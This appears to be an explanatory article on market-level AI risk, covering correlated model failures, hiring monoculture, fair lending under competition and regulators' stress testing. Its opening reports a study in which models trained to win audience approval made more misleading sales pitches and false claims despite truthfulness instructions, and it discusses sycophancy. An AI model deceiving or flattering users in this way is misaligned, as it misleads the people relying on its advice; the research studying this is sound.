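The share of misleading messages rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product information didn't mention silicone. Populist campaign statements and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour also became more common, though not everyone would count populism as misalignment.

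Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. For example, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different ways of training Llama. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. Misleading sales pitches again became more common, by 18% on average, but false election claims did not.

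The gains in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou suggest that real users might punish false claims if they could check them.

Two features of the experiment explain much of the contrast with the theory. The competing messages promoted the same product or candidate, so no competitor had a reason to correct a false claim. The audience also had to judge by the messages alone, whereas the user in the theory knows how each model behaves and can allow for its bias. A buyer who compares sellers of rival products and can find out which ones exaggerate is closer to the doctor in the first example.

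### Whether users can judge the advice

Users who can check only some of an AI's answers may reward companies for distorting them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as its advertising claims, and a user who doesn't know how reliable it is in her field. They prove that telling the truth is never the company's best policy, however the user chooses which answers to check. If she checks surprising answers much more often than others, the company does best to move some answers toward what she already believes, a form of *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear). The company does best to exaggerate away from her beliefs if she checks all answers equally often.

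So far, market pressure doesn't seem to be making assistants more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but this tendency has not grown since 2024. In their 1,500-person experiment, participants found a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one.

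The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too, yet its advice brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect in either direction. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people allow for the amount of flattery they are used to and still learn from the rest of the advice. If so, the theory's assumption that users can correct for a provider's bias is roughly right for familiar biases but not for new or unusually strong ones.

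### If providers come to share a bias

All 102 models lean toward agreeing with the user, and no weighted mix can cancel a bias that every provider shares. Both papers on market alignment attribute their guarantees to differences between providers. If providers became more alike, users could therefore lose this protection even if each provider became less biased, though this is an inference from the theorems that neither paper tests.

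The doctor's example shows how this could happen. Suppose both companies now sell drug A and get 12 extra points when she prescribes it, whereas before they sold rival drugs and got 15. Each company's interests are now closer to the doctor's. If both reveal nothing, she prescribes A to everybody and each company averages 6 + 12 = 18 points. A company that switched to an honest model would get 10 + 0.6 × 12 = 17.2, so neither switches, and the doctor is right 60% of the time instead of always. Both companies being honest is also an equilibrium, but they both earn less in it. As with accuracy, each model can improve individually while the user loses the benefit of variety.

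The evidence on whether models' values are converging is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models had more similar preferences, even across different kinds of model, and suggested that similar training data might be the cause. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the most capable models from different families share a stable core of values, but successive releases within a family differ.

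Both studies measured the values that models express, which may not match the interests of the companies offering those models. Two drug companies could start from the same language model and train it to recommend different drugs. Conversely, companies whose models express different values may have the same commercial interest in keeping people subscribed. Convergence does no harm if it is toward what the user wants, because any one of the providers would give her good advice.

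## Testing a market of models instead of one model

Suppose five firms offer models that answer yes-or-no questions. Each model is wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, so all five fail the same person once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). The firms then replace their models with five copies of one that is wrong 5% of the time. Every firm's error rate has halved, but all five now fail the same person in 5% of cases, or 5,000 times as often.

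Whether users are worse off depends on how they use the models. The table shows how often a user ends up with a wrong answer.

| How the user gets an answer | Five independent models, each wrong 10% of the time | Five copies of a model that is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one model at random | 10% | 5% |
| Follows the majority | 0.9% | 5% |
| Consults all five and recognises the right answer | 0.001% | 5% |

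Testing one model at a time measures only the first row. That is enough for people who ask one model and accept its answer, and they gain from the change, but it doesn't show that the other users lose.

A small shared flaw can remove most of the benefit of having several models. Suppose each of the five original models is still wrong 10% of the time, but all five now fail together in 4% of cases, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty source. Their other errors are independent. Each model's individual score is unchanged, but the chance that all five fail the same person rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 25.

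### What a market-level test could report

| Measure | What it counts | Data it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social loss | Users who end up with a wrong prediction after choosing a provider | Every model's answers to the same cases, the right answers, and users' choices | Prices and the effort of comparing providers |
| Joint failure | Cases that every model gets wrong | Every model's answers to the same cases, and the right answers | Whether users can tell which model is right |
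| Systemic exclusion | Applicants whom every firm rejects | Different firms' decisions about the same person | Whether the person was qualified, and whether there were enough places |
| Correlated errors | Mistakes that coincide more often than a named baseline predicts | Every model's answers, the right answers and a baseline | How many people the models fail |

Joint failure is the easiest of these to measure for AI models, because a tester needs no data about users. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 deliberately difficult cases from real patients. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and there was only one case that all seven passed. They all missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. Because the cases were few and hard, the result is weak evidence about ordinary patients.

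The count also depends on what the tester regards as a failure. In one *ClinEdge* case, all seven systems chose the right option, but three had misread the image. The graders failed those three, which would have passed a test that scored only the chosen option.

Adding another model can never increase joint failure, so a tester must report how many models the figure covers. Even a sixth "model" that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would, on average, halve the joint failures of the other five. Joint failure therefore means little unless the tester also reports each model's accuracy.

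None of the four measures takes full account of prices or limited capacity. In the simulated freight market of Ezaki and colleagues, a test of the agents' choices on the first day would not have shown how full carriers and rising prices later spread out the demand. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that such one-off tests overstate the danger in these markets, though the test would also not have shown the higher prices that shippers paid. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that drug companies using the same algorithm to find promising compounds wouldn't all pursue its first choice, because only one company can patent it.

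Hedden and Raghavan call for studies of how real markets respond in "natural experiments", where firms move toward or away from a shared algorithm for reasons unrelated to the study.

### Measuring rejection by every employer

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* studies the vendor pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The researchers obtained its recommendations on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Unlike most hiring data, these records link the same person's applications to different employers.

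Among people who applied to four positions, pymetrics rejected 10% for all four. Among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% for all ten. As a rough comparison, pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position rejected that share independently, about 3% of people would be rejected for all four positions (0.418⁴) and 0.02% for all ten. The researchers also found significantly more people rejected everywhere than predicted by a more careful baseline that used each position's own rejection rate.

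It is less clear how much of this excess comes from the shared vendor. The researchers compared the excess with results from an earlier study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that study, rejections coincided no more often than they would if the companies had decided independently. But the invented applications were designed to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant may be rejected everywhere even if employers decide independently. The pymetrics data contain no separate measure of applicants' ability that could settle the question.

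The researchers also had pymetrics score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each person, so nobody was rejected everywhere. But applicants who stuck to positions related to their earlier choices would have needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A vendor can easily repeat this test because its software can score anyone for any job, whereas nobody could ask human recruiters at hundreds of companies to do the same.

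### Fair lenders in an unfair market

A regulator may require a lender's model to give *equal opportunity*, meaning that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of an offer regardless of their group. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) applies this standard to a whole market by comparing groups on the chance that people who would repay get at least one offer. It proves that a market can fail the standard even when every lender in it meets the standard.

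In the simplest example, two lenders have plenty of data on one group of borrowers, and each trains its own model for that group. Neither has enough data on a second group, so both buy the same model from another company. Suppose every model wrongly rejects 10% of the people who would repay, and the lenders' own models make independent errors. The table shows what happens to 1,000 people in each group who would repay.

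| Good borrowers wrongly rejected | First group, separate models | Second group, shared model |
|---|---|---|
| By the first lender | 100 | 100 |
| By the second lender | 100 | 100 |
| By both | 10 | 100 |

Each lender treats the groups equally, but good borrowers in the second group are ten times as likely to get no loan. The gap is 9 percentage points, or β(1 − β), where β is the share of good borrowers whom each model rejects. If the lenders' models have rejection rates β₁ and β₂, the gap is

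√(β₁(1 − β₁)β₂(1 − β₂)) × |ρ₁ − ρ₂|,

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between the lenders' errors in the two groups. A similar gap can arise without a shared model if both lenders serve everybody in one group but each reaches only part of the other. People whom only one lender serves have no second chance.

These results assume that a second offer is worth nothing. In the example, good borrowers in both groups get 1.8 offers on average, so the gap would disappear if a second offer were worth as much as the first. A second offer does have some value, because the borrower can take the lower interest rate.

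Correcting each lender's model can make a fair market less fair. Suppose the shared model still wrongly rejects 10% of good borrowers in the second group, while the lenders' own models each wrongly reject 20% in the first group, with an error correlation of 0.375. Each lender treats the first group worse, but the market is fair because 10% of good borrowers in each group are rejected by both lenders. For the first group, that figure is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.16 = 0.1.

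Each lender now corrects its model by approving a random half of the applicants it would have rejected in the first group. Each then rejects 10% of good borrowers in both groups. If the lenders make their random choices independently, both lenders reject only 2.5% of good borrowers in the first group, compared with 10% in the second. The gap between the groups in rejection by both lenders has grown from zero to 7.5 percentage points, although no good borrower has lost an offer.

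In another example from the paper, good borrowers do lose. Lender A serves both groups, while lender B serves only the first group and never makes a mistake. Lender A makes no mistakes with the second group but wrongly rejects, say, 10% of good borrowers in the first. Those borrowers can all go to lender B, so every good borrower gets a loan. If a regulator makes lender A treat both groups equally, the most accurate way to comply may be to also reject 10% of good borrowers in the second group, who can't borrow from lender B.

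Gradwohl and colleagues also trained simple models using records of about 890,000 loans from the online platform Lending Club. The data didn't include race or gender, so they compared people with and without a mortgage. When two lenders competed for the same borrowers and trained their models on 300 loans, correcting the models for fairness widened the market-wide gap between the two groups in nearly 80% of runs. With 100,000 loans, it did so in 16% to 30% of runs, depending on how the lenders' models differed.

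These figures show how often the gap grew, not by how much. In one of the paper's runs, the correction reduced one lender's gap from 3.4 to 1.0 percentage points but increased the market's gap from 0.02 to 0.44.

In a market-level comparison of ten language models in hiring, Bone and colleagues found that the share of candidates whom at least nine models passed over ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across eight combinations of race, gender and age.

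### When training more models helps

A vendor that serves many firms might try to prevent joint failures by giving each firm a different model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how well this can work if the vendor has only one dataset. It requires every model to be accurate by itself, which rules out tricks such as tossing a coin.

If each of k models was trained on its own dataset and had a probability q of being wrong about a particular person, all of them would be wrong with probability qᵏ. How close a vendor can get to that probability with one dataset depends on why the models are wrong. Suppose q is 10%. If the cause is the data, and one dataset in ten causes the mistake in every model trained on it, five models trained on one dataset will all be wrong 10% of the time. If the cause is the *seed*, the random numbers used in training, and one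 seed in ten causes the mistake whatever the dataset, five models with different seeds will all be wrong only once in 100,000 cases.

Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for training methods that depend little on which dataset the vendor happens to have. Let s be the chance that two datasets, used with the same seed, lead to different answers about the person. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √s of datasets, the chance that all k models fail the person is at most

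(2q + √s)ᵏ.

With q at 5%, s at 1% and five models, this is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. A stable training method can still produce varied mistakes, because it is stable only if the seed stays the same. Most of its mistakes must therefore come from the seed, so a model trained with a new seed may get the same person right.

In this example, the guarantee may not hold for up to 10% of datasets, which is a large gap. Stable methods also need much more data than ordinary ones. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a vendor would usually do better to collect k times as much data and train each model on a separate part, unless it needs stability for another reason.

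If the data contain nothing about some group of people, only more data can help. Suppose a group of qualified people makes up 1% of applicants, and the vendor trains its models on records of 100 past applicants. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody from this group (0.99¹⁰⁰). Nothing in the data would then show that these people are qualified, so every model may reject them, whether the vendor trains five models or fifty. The vendor needs 459 records to reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%, and 688 to reduce it to 0.1%.

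Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can always avoid this problem. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to keep every person's risk of joint failure below γ grows in proportion to log(1/γ). The models could each approve a few unfamiliar kinds of people as a guess, but a model that approves too many becomes inaccurate. In the paper's construction, if each model may be wrong about at most 1% of people, any group of fewer than 50 models approves less than half of the unfamiliar kinds.

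A vendor that can't get more data can still split its data among several models. Earlier research implies that, if a perfect rule exists for the models to find, two models trained on separate halves of the data can fail together less often than one model trained on all of it fails in the worst case. But splitting doesn't help the rare group. Suppose the vendor splits 500 records among five models, and one record is enough to learn that the group is qualified. Each model has a 37% chance of missing the group. All five miss it only if none of the 500 records comes from the group, and the chance of that is 0.7%. The chance is the same if all five models learn from all 500 records, so splitting makes each model worse without making joint failure rarer.

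A market-level test can overlook the same people, because a random test set of 100 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from the rare group. Testers would have to look for such groups deliberately.

### Who could run the tests

Public leaderboards already have much of the data needed to measure how often models fail together. The two that Kim and colleagues used hold many models' answers to the same questions, so anyone can count the questions that every model in a given set got wrong. But exam questions aren't a sample of what people ask, and the answers don't show which models people choose.

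Many questions people ask have no answer key, and developers often use one model to grade the others. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. A market-level test that relied on such a grader would miss some of the failures it was meant to count.

Comparing the meaning of models' answers may not predict which models will fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), picking models whose answers differed more in meaning did not reduce shared failures once the researchers held constant an estimate of how similarly the models produce their answers. According to the paper, a useful audit has to check any such measure against actual failures.

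In hiring, audits usually examine one tool at a time. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers. The city's sample calculation appears to merge all the data, which averages over employers instead of following applicants from one employer to another, so it doesn't test the market.

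Merging results across positions can also hide discrimination. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign if the difference is statistically significant. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* examined each position separately and found that about one in ten fell short of this standard for Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

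Public agencies mostly lack the data to detect systemic exclusion. Large American employers report the make-up of their workforce to the government, but only as totals, so officials can't tell whether several firms rejected the same person. The people whom every firm rejects may also share no legally protected trait. Counting vendors doesn't solve the problem, since a single vendor may supply models that behave differently, and models from separate vendors can still make the same decisions. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) likewise distinguishes the risk of many users depending on one model from the risk of several models failing in the same way.

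The researchers who studied pymetrics recommend that agencies use their investigative powers to get vendors' records. They also want legislators to consider giving researchers access by law, as the European Union does for very large online platforms. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing so.

British financial authorities are closer to testing many firms' systems together. In January, a parliamentary committee told the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests of AI-driven shocks (Gerace, 2026, *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*). Sarah Breeden replied for the Bank in April, agreeing that stress tests are useful and adding that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd (Breeden,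 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

A forum of banks, technology companies and other experts that advises the two authorities has gone further. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record a warning that similar models could cause correlated errors across institutions even if they come from different vendors. At a June 2026 meeting, members said that such errors may be noticed only when someone compares firms, so tests may have to cover several firms at once. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) state that these are members' views and not official policy.

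Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank of England was still considering a stress test in October. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's November financial stability assessment examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information. Studying market turmoil would not show whether every bank refuses the same borrower.

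### What a developer can be responsible for

Developers can object that they don't control the result of a market-level test. If a rival copies a developer's model, joint failure may rise even though the developer has changed nothing. A developer also can't know which mistakes its rivals' next models will make.

This is a good reason not to approve or reject a single model based on joint failure alone. Joint failure is still worth measuring, just as traffic authorities measure delays that no single driver controls. Joint failure results can help regulators and buyers, such as a hospital that wants a second model to check the first.

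Sometimes one company controls much of the result. All the models in the pymetrics data came from one vendor, and 42 of them screened applicants for more than one company. Such a vendor could count the people whom all its models reject and give its clients models that make different mistakes. The methods of Cohen and colleagues suit this situation.

Developers could report how a new model does on the cases that every rival on a named list got wrong on a given date. Amazon's improved text service, which Toups and colleagues audited, would have shown no net gain on this measure. A developer could raise this score by making its model guess at random, so it would also have to publish the model's overall accuracy.

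Such comparisons also require firms to reveal their models' outputs for individual cases. If lenders or sellers shared these outputs directly, they might use them to avoid competing for the same customers. An independent tester could instead collect the outputs and publish only the totals.
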